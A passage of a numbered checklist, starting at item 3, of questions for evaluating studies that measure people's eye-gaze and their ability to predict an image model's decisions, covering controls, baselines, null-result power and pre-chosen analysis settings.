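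3. How well does the gaze of people who know nothing about the model score on the same pictures?
4. Did an untrained group do the same tasks the same number of times?
5. Did people predict the model on new pictures, judge altered ones or state its rule, and did they beat simple strategies such as always giving the commonest answer?
6. Among trained people, did those with higher gaze scores predict the model better, after allowing for their skill at the task itself?
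7. If the claim is that something did not change, how large a change could the study have missed?
8. Does the result hold both when the model is right and when it is wrong?
9. Did the researchers choose the blur, the score and the comparison maps before they saw the results?
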